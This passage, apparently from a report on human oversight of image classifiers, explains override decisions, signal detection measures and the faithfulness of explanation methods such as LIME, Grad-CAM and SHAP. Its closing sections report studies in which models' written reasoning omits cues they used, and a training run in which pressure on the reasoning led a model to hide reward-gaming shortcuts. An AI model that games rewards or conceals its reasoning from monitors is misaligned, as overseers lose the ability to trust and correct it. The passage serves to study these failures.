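| Override only "husky" | 337.5 | 25 | 362.5 |
| Override everything | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Override only "wolf" | 162.5 | 75 | 237.5 |

Here, overriding means setting the output aside and looking at the animal. The overseer may well still label it "wolf". Changing every "wolf" to "husky" without looking would be a mistake, because 60% of these outputs are right.

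### Knowing the site as well as the cue

At the original site, both kinds of output are wrong only 5% of the time, so the overseer should override neither. The basis is the same at both sites, but snow appears with each animal at different rates from one site to the other, and a heatmap does not show that.

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines a cue as spurious when its frequency within a class differs between the training and test data, which nobody can check by examining a single photograph.

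An overseer who knows the basis but not the site can do harm. Suppose the overseer decides that snow is a bad reason for calling an animal a wolf, and overrides every "wolf" output at the original site. Of 1,000 photographs, the machine labels 500 "wolf", 25 of them wrongly. The overseer would mislabel 75, and the burden of intervening would equal that of another 50 errors.

An overseer who knows both can work out the error rates of 40% and 20% without checking any outputs. A ranger at the new site might know, for example, that the local huskies sleep outdoors in the snow, while the developers do not. A ranger who learns the basis can use this knowledge to predict the classifier's errors. With a few hundred correctly labelled photographs from the site, the ranger could get the same rates by counting errors, without knowing the basis. Knowing the basis is therefore most useful where labels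 are scarce and people know the place well.

The site matters even to an overseer who has already looked at the animal. Suppose the overseer thinks an animal in the snow is a husky, while the classifier answers "wolf", and assume that the overseer is right 85% of the time whatever the background. Bayes' rule, which combines the two pieces of evidence, gives the chance that the animal is a husky:

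- At the original site it is (0.05 × 0.85) / (0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.15), or about 23%, so the overseer should defer to the classifier.
- At the new site it is (0.60 × 0.85) / (0.60 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.15), or about 79%, so the overseer should keep "husky".

At the original site, this overseer should always defer, and so has no effect on the labels. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) used a mathematical model to measure how much a person's actions influence the outcome in such situations. They found that the person's share of that influence is often low, even when the person formally performs major functions.

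### Right outputs on an unsound basis

A basis is sound if its features occur with the class wherever people will use the system. The shape of a muzzle might qualify, but snow does not. An output can be right or wrong whether its basis is sound or unsound.

| | Sound basis | Unsound basis |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | A wolf recognised by its muzzle: accept | A wolf recognised by snow: accept, but consider withdrawal |
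| Output is wrong | A husky with an unusually wolf-like muzzle: override | A husky called "wolf" because of snow: override and consider withdrawal |

The top right cell is the difficult one. The override rule concerns the label, which is correct here, so the overseer should accept the output even if it is right only by luck. Rejecting it leads either to a worse label or to the same label after extra work. If the overseer cannot tell whether the output is right, the decision depends on p, and an unsound basis raises p only where the cue has become less reliable.

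The unsound basis matters more for withdrawal, because that decision concerns future inputs. Suppose the snow melts at the original site. The classifier now labels every photograph "husky" and is wrong about half of them. During the winter 95% of its outputs were right, so counting errors would not have revealed the problem. Knowing the basis would not have improved the decision on any single winter photograph, but an overseer who knew it could have foreseen the failure and restricted the classifier to the winter months.

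*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* gives a medical example with the same structure. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, and a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It is then right about many patients who have a tube but misses fluid in patients without one, including those not yet treated. Overriding the correct outputs would help neither group. The hospital would do better to stop using the classifier for patients without tubes.

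Following the override rule sometimes means withdrawing the classifier. At the new site, the overseer should override "wolf" every time, which amounts to withdrawing the classifier for photographs with snow. If 80% of the husky photographs there had snow, "husky" would be wrong 33% of the time. The error rates for both outputs would then exceed the 25% threshold, and the overseer should stop using the classifier altogether.

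Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) explain in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to disregard or override an output and to interrupt the system, for instance with a stop button.

### Discernment and suspicion

The override rule describes what an overseer should do, while Langer and colleagues (2024) use signal detection theory to describe what overseers actually do. They treat errors as the signal, and count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors. Researchers have to choose a standard of fairness before studying unfair outputs, because without one there is no fact about which outputs the overseer should have caught.

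The theory separates two reasons why an overseer might override more often. One is better sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. The other is a lower criterion, which means that the overseer needs less evidence of an error before acting. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the overseer overrides and F the share of right outputs that the overseer overrides. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

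c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formulas assume that the apparent evidence of error follows one bell curve for correct outputs and another, centred on a higher value, for wrong ones. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two peaks. The overseer overrides every output whose apparent evidence of error exceeds a threshold, and the criterion, c, is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks.

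Suppose an overseer starts to receive explanations and then overrides more often.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 40% | 60% |
| Right outputs overridden | 10% | 22% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.77 | 0.26 |

The explanations made the overseer more suspicious but no better at telling the system's errors from its correct answers. A warning that the system makes mistakes might have had the same effect. Someone who looked only at the first row would wrongly conclude that the overseer had become better at finding errors.

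Measuring d′ requires a test with many errors. An overseer who happens to catch all five errors in a small test has an H of 100%, for which z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of errors, which gives 5.5/6, or 92%. It also recommends estimating sensitivity over several tests.

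Greater suspicion can still be an improvement. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the overseer in the table catches 20 more errors at the price of overriding 108 more right outputs. If 400 are wrong, as with "wolf" at the new site, the same change catches 80 more errors and affects only 72 more right outputs. The best criterion therefore depends on how common errors are and on what each outcome costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the formula, which in the terms used here becomes

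β = (share of right outputs / share of wrong outputs) × (cost of overriding a right output / gain from overriding a wrong one)

The overseer should override when the evidence is more than β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. In the snow example, overriding a right output loses qL + k, or 0.25L, and overriding a wrong one gains (1 − q)L − k, or 0.75L. This makes β 0.5 for "wolf" and 1.33 for "husky" at the new site. The overseer should therefore override "wolf" unless there is fairly strong evidence for it, but override "husky" only if there is some evidence against it. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) also concludes that an optimal overseer uses two criteria, depending on the system's output.

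Knowing about the snow justifies this difference in criterion, but it does not help the overseer tell which 300 of the 750 "wolf" outputs are wrong, because all 750 have the same basis.

Experiments have found shifts in criterion without a gain in sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether sets of words contained a given theme. Those who received AI recommendations needed less evidence to say yes than those who worked without AI, but their sensitivity did not differ significantly. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as overseers. Each model reviewed restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements, along with an account of how an assistant had supposedly checked them. The researchers varied only how detailed this account was and whether labels linked the customer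 reviews to restaurants.

Without the labels, overseers caught about 99% of the errors with no explanation and all of them with a detailed one, but the share of correct recommendations they rejected rose from 39% to 60%. They became more inclined to reject recommendations (the criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.59), while their ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones improved only slightly (d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.66). Chen and colleagues calculated that, with equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations, the detailed explanation would be worth having only if missing an error were about 15 times as bad as rejecting a correct recommendation.

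The task always displayed the review that revealed the error, so an explanation could do little to help or hinder overseers in finding it. The effect also varied widely between models. One went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting nearly all of them, while two models from Anthropic changed much less. The study is therefore stronger evidence that explanations can make overseers more suspicious than it is evidence that explanations cannot help them find errors.

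### Three measures of an explanation's value

An explanation's usefulness can be measured by how much it improves decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes three measures based on this idea. Each requires a precisely defined decision, with a list of possible actions, an unknown fact, and a score for each action under each possible value of the fact. The measures compare people with an ideal reasoner, who knows how all the available information relates to the fact and always takes the action with the highest expected score.

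The first measure, a theoretical ceiling, is the ideal reasoner's score with the full input minus its score with only the base rates. Someone who knows only that the wolves and huskies are equally common can be right 50% of the time. If a perfect reader could identify every animal from its photograph, the ceiling would be 50 percentage points. The ceiling is the same for every explanation method, and if it is low, no explanation can help much.

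The second measure is how much an explanation could add to a person's own decisions. It compares how well the ideal reasoner does with those decisions alone and with the explanation as well. Suppose the overseer is right 85% of the time and the explanation shows only whether there is snow. At the original site, snow alone identifies 95% of the animals, so the explanation adds 10 points. At the new site it adds nothing, because the best guess is the overseer's own label whether or not there is snow.

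The third measure is the explanation's effect on behaviour, which requires an experiment. Researchers give the explanation to some people and not to others, then compare the groups' average scores. The effect can be negative if the explanation misleads people. If the result is disappointing, comparing it with the other two measures helps show whether the explanation contained nothing new or people failed to use what it contained.

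Guo and colleagues applied the measures to four tasks. The first was deciding whether to biopsy patients with chest X-rays. A biopsy scored 1 if the patient was ill and 0 if not, and no biopsy scored 0.5. The ceiling was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score an ideal reasoner could get without any information about the patient. Examples of similar patients conveyed more on their own than heatmap-type explanations from LIME and a similar method, SHAP, but none added much to the human decisions. Guo and colleagues derived those decisions from radiology reports with a fixed rule, so this result does not show how doctors would use the explanations.

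Two further tasks used data from earlier experiments with people. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without explanations, they achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain over the base rates. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the classifier raised accuracy by 10 points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words also raised it by 7, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Random highlights contain no information about the classifier's basis, so much of the improvement may have come from something other than knowing that basis.

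In the other experiment, participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive. Four types of explanation changed accuracy by −2 to +1 points. The second measure was close to zero for almost all of them, so the explanations added little to what people had already worked out from the text. Guo and colleagues note that their method would have predicted this before the experiment.

In the last task, an auditor used short descriptions of the features most active inside a language model to decide whether developers had trained the model on toxic comments. Three features provided nearly all the useful information, but accuracy rose by only 2 points with three features and 4 points with five, so the auditor left most of that information unused. The auditor was itself a language model, so people might do better or worse.

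### When an explanation adds information

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from the input and the output cannot improve the expected score of an ideal reasoner who already has both, because such a reasoner could compute the explanation unaided. By the same argument, the output adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who sees everything the classifier sees. Anyone who expects such an explanation to help is therefore assuming that the person receiving it is not an ideal reasoner.

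The proof depends on two assumptions that often fail in practice. One is that the overseer sees the whole input. In emergency radiology, the program may receive scanner settings that the radiologist never looks at. An explanation that traces a flag to an unusual setting then gives even an ideal reasoner new information. Guo and colleagues acknowledge a related exception, in which people see a simplified version of the input while the explanation comes from the original.

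The other assumption is that the reasoner already knows how the classifier behaves. An overseer may be unsure whether a classifier relies on snow or on the shape of the muzzle. A wolf in the snow gets the output "wolf" either way, so the photograph and the output cannot settle the question, but a faithful heatmap can. The heatmap would not improve an ideal reasoner's label, since such a reasoner could identify the animal without the classifier. It could improve the decision to withdraw, because the reasoner's uncertainty is then about the classifier itself. The audit task is arguably another such case, since two language models could produce the same text with different features active inside them.

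In other cases, explanations can help only because people have limited time and skill. Guo and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. A person may miss information in the input, as when a radiologist overlooks a faint patch that a heatmap marks. The heatmap only makes it easier to find a patch that was already on the scan. Or a person may have all the relevant knowledge but combine it badly under time pressure. An explanation may then help them check the output quickly, since an output based on features they also consider important is more likely to be right.

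Even people with such limitations need some prior knowledge. An overseer who knows nothing about how often snow appears with wolves or huskies at a site has no grounds for judging the output, and a heatmap highlighting the snow does not provide any. Telling this person that the label "wolf" is wrong 40% of the time at that site would help more.

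## How do explanation methods show the basis of a judgement, and how accurate are they?

Explanation methods estimate the basis of a classifier's output indirectly, because an image network contains millions of adjustable numbers and none is labelled with a feature such as "snow". Some methods alter the picture and record how the output changes. Others trace the calculation back through the network or find training pictures that resemble the new one. Models that produce text can also write out their reasoning.

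These estimates differ in faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation shows the basis the classifier actually used. Faithfulness is hard to check because, as *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out, there is no known correct explanation to compare against. People can draw a box around the dog in a photograph, but the classifier's evidence is internal and may not coincide with the dog.

### Hiding parts of the picture

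LIME, which produced the heatmaps in the original husky experiment, needs no access to the network's internals. Ribeiro and colleagues designed it to work in five steps:

1. Divide the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score for the class in question.
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts the score from which patches are visible, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
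5. Highlight the patches that raise the score most.

The formula is a weighted sum, with one weight for each patch. LIME chooses the formula g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the classifier, and Ω(g) penalises complicated formulas, which in practice limits how many patches can have a weight. L measures how badly the formula fits the recorded scores:

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

In this sum, z is an altered copy of the original picture x, z′ records which of the copy's patches are visible, and πₓ(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like x.

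Suppose a photograph has only two patches, the animal and the snow. With both hidden, the classifier gives "wolf" a score of 0.50. The score is 0.55 with only the animal visible, 0.90 with only the snow and 0.95 with both. The formula 0.50 + 0.05 × animal + 0.40 × snow reproduces all four scores when a visible patch counts as 1 and a hidden one as 0. An overseer who sees these weights can tell that the snow raised the score eight times as much as the animal did.

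A real classifier's score may not behave like a weighted sum even for small changes to the picture, in which case there may be no faithful formula for LIME to find. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the formula fits the recorded scores and showing users the result, which would at least warn them of a poor fit. Hiding patches also fails when the classifier relies on a property of the whole picture. For example, if it labels sepia photographs "retro", no single patch is responsible for the label.

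Shapley values share out the credit by a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members. The value of a feature is the average change in the score when that feature joins the others, taken over every order in which the features could be added:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of features that leave out feature i. There are n features in total, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are visible.

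Two features can be added in two orders. Adding the snow first raises the score from 0.50 to 0.90, and adding it second raises the score from 0.55 to 0.95. The gain is 0.40 each time, so the snow's Shapley value is 0.40. The animal adds 0.05 in either order, so its value is 0.05. The two values sum to 0.45, which is the whole rise from 0.50 to 0.95. Shapley values always sum to the total change in the score.

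The result is harder to interpret when features overlap. Suppose the animal alone also gave a score of 0.90. The snow would then add 0.40 if it came first but only 0.05 if it came second. Its average contribution would be 0.225, the same as the animal's. An overseer might conclude from the equal values that the classifier needs both features, although either one alone gives nearly the same score as both.

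The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, so a picture with 50 patches has over a thousand trillion. Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of these sets. One version fits a weighted sum, as LIME does, with weights chosen so that the result approximates these values.

LIME and SHAP also have to replace a hidden patch with something, and the choice of replacement can change the explanation. The classifier in the husky experiment labelled a picture "wolf" whenever the background at the bottom was light. Covering the snow with white would probably have left the label unchanged, so the explanation would have given the snow little weight.

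### Tracing the score back

With access to the network's internals, a program can produce a heatmap in a single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust the network, applied here to the pixels. The simplest kind of heatmap, a gradient map, shows how fast the class score changes when each pixel changes slightly. The pixels the score is sensitive to may differ from the pixels that produced it. If a large snowfield has already pushed the score as high as it can go, dimming one white pixel doesn't change the score, and the snow may look unimportant. Gradient maps are also speckled, which SmoothGrad reduces by averaging the maps of many copies of the picture with random noise added.

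Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in 2017, works on a late layer of a convolutional network. By that point the network has reduced the picture to a coarse grid, often 7 cells by 7, with hundreds of channels. Each channel holds a number for every cell, which is high where the channel's pattern is present. Grad-CAM first calculates how much each channel k matters for class c:

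αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Here yᶜ is the score for the class, Aᵏᵢⱼ is the channel's number in the cell at row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells. The fraction with the ∂ signs is the slope of the score with respect to that number, so αₖ is the average slope over the grid. The heatmap is then

ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

where ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Suppose one channel responds to pale ground and has a weight of 0.5, while another responds to muzzles and has a weight of 0.1. A snowy cell with a pale-ground value of 4 gets 2.0, and a cell with a muzzle value of 3 gets 0.3. After the program has stretched the grid over the photograph, the overseer sees the snow glow and the muzzle stay dim.

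Each cell in the heatmap's 7-by-7 grid covers about 2% of the picture, which is too coarse to separate a muzzle from the snow beside it. ReLU also removes any evidence against the class being explained. An overseer who wants to know what made the classifier nearly answer "husky" needs a second heatmap for that class.

### What a heatmap leaves out

A heatmap can mark the right region of an image without showing which property of that region counted, as the fox pictures in Colin and colleagues' experiment suggested. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin shows one photograph of a dog with two heatmaps, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The heatmaps are nearly identical, and both cover the dog's face. Someone who saw only the flute heatmap might think that the network had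 sensible evidence.

In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) met the same limit in practice. They built a harbour seal detector using 1,974 drone photographs from Glacier Bay. In one photograph, it labelled a patch of black ice as a seal with a confidence of 0.58. Heatmaps from three methods, including LIME, all marked the ice. That rules out the surroundings as the main cause, but the heatmaps don't show whether the detector was responding to the patch's darkness, outline or texture.

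Altering an image region in several ways can narrow down what a judgement is based on. In 76 test images, Zhou and colleagues masked the important parts of each detected seal, replaced them with noise, or blurred them.

| Change to the seal | Average fall in confidence | Detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0.97 | 97% |
| Noise | 0.87 | 80% |
| Blur | 0.27 | 21% |

Most detections remained after blurring, which removes fine texture but keeps the general shape. Zhou and colleagues infer that the detector relies on body contours and coherent patterns. This would explain why it could mistake a seal-shaped piece of dark ice for a seal. The experiment provides less evidence about background cues. Covering the seal shows that the detector relies on it, but testing whether the detector also relies on the ice would require changing the ice around an intact seal.

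Heatmaps also work poorly for outputs that depend on something being absent. If a classifier answers "no bleed" because it found no suspicious patch anywhere in the scan, there is no natural region to mark, even though a missed bleed is the error a radiologist most needs to catch.

### Concepts and training examples

Some methods report the basis of a judgement as a named property instead of a place in the image. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). To test whether snow matters to the class "wolf", a developer collects pictures of snow and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and records the activity in one layer. The developer then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activity, which gives a direction v in that layer that corresponds to "more snowy".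 For each wolf photograph, the developer calculates whether a small step along v would raise the "wolf" score. The TCAV score is the share of wolf photographs for which it would. Repeating the procedure with random pictures in place of the snow pictures shows how high a score can get by chance.

A score of 0.9 means that more snow would raise the "wolf" score in 90% of wolf photographs. This describes how the classifier treats a whole class, so it is more relevant to deciding whether to withdraw the classifier than whether to override a single judgement. The score reflects only the direction of the effect, not its size, so a concept that adds a negligible amount to every wolf picture gets 1.0. Someone also has to think of a concept, such as snow, before testing for it.

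Training examples can suggest what a judgement was based on. The simplest way to use them is to display the training pictures that produce network activity most similar to that produced by the picture being judged. If a husky labelled "wolf" appears beside five wolves standing in snow, the overseer can guess that snow was the cue, though the five pictures will have other things in common too.

Influence functions pick out the training pictures that did most to produce the output. Koh and Liang, in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), estimate how the loss on a new picture would change if one training picture z counted slightly more:

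influence = −∇L(new picture)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The two ∇L terms are lists of slopes that show how the loss on each picture responds to the network's adjustable numbers, and H describes how those slopes change. A large negative result marks a training picture that supported the output. The estimate is meant to save the developer from retraining the network without each picture in turn. Basu, Pope and Feizi compared it with retraining in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021) and found that it was often wrong for deep networks. Bae and colleagues argued a year later that it tracks a different quantity, the effect of removing a picture while keeping the network close to its present state. That may still help a developer find mislabelled pictures, but an overseer can't take it to mean that the answer would have been different without the picture.

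### Splitting a network's activity into features

A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without a list prepared in advance. It is a second, smaller program that learns to compress and rebuild the activity z in one layer of the network:

c = ReLU(Wz + b)
ẑ = Dc + d

W, b, D and d are numbers that it learns. The list c usually has more entries than z, but training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activity and the total size of the entries:

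‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ cᵢ

The penalty, with strength λ, leaves most entries at zero for any one picture, so a few active features have to account for that picture. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most. An overseer could in principle receive a short list such as "snow, pale fur, conifer".

Such a list describes what the network has detected, which may include things that do not affect its answer. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the information a network encodes from the information it relies on. A bird classifier may encode the background and still give the same label when only the background changes. To show that the network relies on a concept, a researcher has to change that concept inside the network and check whether the output changes.

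Fel and colleagues at the company Goodfire worked with CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. They used a sparse autoencoder to identify spurious concepts automatically, then trained the classifier not to rely on them. In a setting where a spurious cue was correlated with the diagnosis, accuracy for the patient group it had classified worst rose to its ceiling. This is better evidence that the method found the right features than a plausible name for a feature, because removing reliance on the wrong ones would not have fixed the errors.

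Their bird experiments also show a weakness in methods that look for a single direction, as TCAV does. After the use of two standard techniques for removing information about the background from the network's activity, a linear test could no longer find that information, but a test that also considered how pairs of values vary together could. So a negative result from a linear test doesn't show that the concept is gone.

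### Does the heatmap depend on what the classifier learned?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised two basic tests of faithfulness in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The first replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, often layer by layer starting at the output, and redraws the heatmap. A network with random weights has learned nothing about wolves, so a heatmap that stays the same cannot show what the trained network learned. The second test trains the network on shuffled labels and checks whether the heatmap changes.

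Guided backpropagation and deconvolution, which produce crisp outlines of objects, are the best-known methods to fail the randomisation test, as their maps hardly changed when the model's weights were made random. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, since a method can respond to the weights and still be uninformative.

*FedXCrop* (2026) repeated the first test on a crop disease classifier, using 40 pictures of apple leaves. The table gives the average rank correlation between the heatmaps before and after. A value of 1 means the order of the pixels stayed the same, and values near 0 mean the heatmap depends on the learned weights.

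| Layers with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the four blocks before it | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad partly failed the randomization test. With a random output layer, the network could no longer tell diseases apart, but the heatmaps looked much as before because they follow low-level structure in the picture, such as edges and spots. SmoothGrad marked the diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM did, so an overseer choosing by appearance might have preferred it, even though it depended less on what the classifier had learned.

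The result for SmoothGrad does not hold for every network. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), SmoothGrad was among the methods that responded most to random weights in a vision transformer, a newer type of network, whereas Grad-CAM's response stood out only in convolutional networks. Results also depend on how similarity is measured, because smooth heatmaps can look alike overall but differ in which areas they mark as most important. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared one set of heatmaps before and after randomisation and found a similarity of 0.963 by a common measure, which suggests almost no change. But the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, barely above the 0.10 expected by chance.

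### Deleting and restoring the evidence

A more direct test is the deletion test, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in 2018. A program removes pixels from the picture, starting with those the heatmap marks as most important, and records the class score after each step. If the heatmap is faithful, the score drops sharply early on, so the area under the score curve is small. The insertion test starts with a blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score for the heatmap.

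*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) ran both tests on 200 pictures of hand signs.

| Order of pixels | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |

The difference is 0.807 for Grad-CAM and 0.394 for random order. The paper concludes that the network relies on the marked region as evidence. That is plausible, but random order is a weak baseline, because a map that outlined the hand without using the network might also have beaten it. A stronger comparison would include such a map, as Colin and colleagues did in their experiment with people.

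Deletion also produces pictures unlike those in the classifier's training data, so a lower score may reflect either the lost evidence or the unfamiliar look of the altered picture. Hooker and colleagues tried to separate these causes by removing the marked pixels from the training pictures and training a new network on what remained. The new network should do badly if those pixels had carried the evidence. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that several explanation methods did little better than random rankings. However, the new network can learn from cues that the old one did not use. Later researchers found that filling the gaps with a fixed colour could also distort the results, and proposed more natural fillings.

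The same paper, a case study on breast MRI, lists other choices that can affect the result of a deletion test, such as the size of the removed pieces and whether the test tracks the score for the predicted class or the correct class. The last choice matters to an overseer whenever the classifier is wrong. If it labels a husky "wolf", the overseer needs a test that tracks the "wolf" score to learn why. Deletion test results for different heatmaps are therefore comparable only when researchers made all these choices the same way. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats conflicts between such measures as a research problem of its own.

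### Why a well-placed heatmap can mislead

Many evaluations avoid these complications by checking whether the heatmap falls on the object. Zhou and colleagues, who studied seals, measured how often the heatmap's strongest point lay inside the box people had drawn around a seal. It did in 95% of cases with LayerCAM, 92% with LIME and 70% with HiResCAM. LayerCAM and HiResCAM are variants of Grad-CAM.

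LayerCAM's placement scores are not enough reason to choose it. If the detector takes some of its evidence from the surrounding ice, a faithful heatmap has to mark the ice and will lose points for doing so. Placement scores would then reward a method for hiding the fault an overseer is looking for. *SVD-Fusion CAM* makes the general point that a well-placed heatmap can be unfaithful and a badly placed one faithful.

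Larger networks do not consistently produce better heatmaps. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) compared smaller and larger versions of several networks. In 24 of 30 comparisons, the difference in heatmap quality was negligible or small.

The evidence suggests that some heatmap methods are accurate on some networks, but it does not support a general ranking of methods. A hospital that wants to use a heatmap method would have to test it on its own classifier, because a good score on another network is only weak evidence that the method will be accurate on the hospital's.

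### Written reasoning

General-purpose models that take text and images can explain an answer in words, often by writing out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike a heatmap, words can name a property, as in "the animal is standing in snow". But the model produces this explanation the same way it produces any other text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the calculation behind the answer.

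Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning is accurate by adding a cue that pushes the model towards one answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) tested models on which of two objects in a picture was nearer to the camera. Some versions of the question contained a written hint, and others had subtler cues, such as a thicker box around one object. Models trained by reinforcement learning, in which right answers earn a reward, mentioned the cues far more often than other models, which almost never did. Even the models trained this way rarely mentioned the thicker box or an object's position on the left or right, although these cues changed their answers.

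The same paper tested 12 models on two collections with natural spurious cues. On Waterbirds, the models' written reasoning cited the background as a reason in 41% to 94% of the cases analysed. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond people are mostly women, the models had to say whether someone was blond. Eleven models never gave the person's gender as a reason, and the twelfth did so in 1% of cases. Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models mention cues that seem reasonable to use and omit those that do not.

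Accuracy fell by 7 to 64 points when a bird's background was unusual, but by no more than 10 points when a person's gender and hair colour went against the pattern, and one model did slightly better on those pictures. Gender probably changed few answers, so many explanations that left it out may have been accurate, which makes the contrast less clear-cut. The larger drops for gender still suggest that some models used it without mentioning it.

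Newer models have the same problem. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) drew marks on a picture and added a written hint, both pointing to the same wrong answer. The table covers three commercial models and, for each, only the questions it had answered correctly without these cues.

| Model and task | Followed the cues | Followed without mentioning either cue |
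|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, art style and similarity | 19 of 22 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna, polygon colours | 12 of 34 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna, recoloured photographs | 0 of 48 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, art style and similarity | 19 of 21 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, polygon colours | 15 of 36 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, recoloured photographs | 2 of 49 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, polygon colours | 20 of 42 | 0 |

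The samples are small and the settings varied, so the table does not support a ranking of the companies. It does show that the results depend heavily on the task. An overseer who had checked GPT-6 Luna's reasoning only on photographs would have had no warning of how it behaved on art.

An explanation can also mention one misleading cue and leave out another. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 50 questions about polygons. Misleading marks in the picture led it to the wrong answer 44 times, and in 40 of those cases its reasoning did not mention the marks. When the researchers added the written hint, the model was wrong 49 times. Its reasoning mentioned only the hint in 35 of those errors and neither cue in 6. A test that counted only errors where no cue was mentioned would therefore have recorded a large improvement, even though the model made more errors.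 When the researchers asked the model to state its evidence and acknowledge any cues, its reasoning mentioned at least one cue on every question in a matched set of 40, but it still got 39 of them wrong.

For an overseer, an acknowledged error is still better than an unacknowledged one, because the text gives a reason to look again. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe another warning sign, reasoning that supports one answer and then abruptly switches to a different one. This sign appeared less often with visual cues than with written ones.

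Another approach tests the reasons a model gives. In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to change a feature that the model's explanation cited, then asked the same question again. If a model cited a racket's strings, for example, they replaced the strings with a solid surface. The model could still answer "racket" if other evidence supported it, but it failed if it still cited the strings. Across 300 pictures, six models scored between 0.44 and 0.60, where 1 means that every new answer and explanation fitted the edited picture. Another language model marked the responses, and using a different marker changed one model's score by 8 points. A model that failed may have misreported its reasons or not detected the change properly, but in both cases its explanation cited something that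 was no longer in the picture.

Training can make written reasoning less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon model. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any released model, that put direct pressure on the written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, although signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. In a comparable run that kept the reasoning out of view, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the decline.

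These shortcuts were ways of gaming a training reward rather than cues in photographs, but the same mechanism would apply to image recognition. If a developer penalised a model for writing "I used the background", the model could learn to omit that sentence while still using the background. An overseer would then read better-sounding reasons for the same answers.

### Classifiers built to be read

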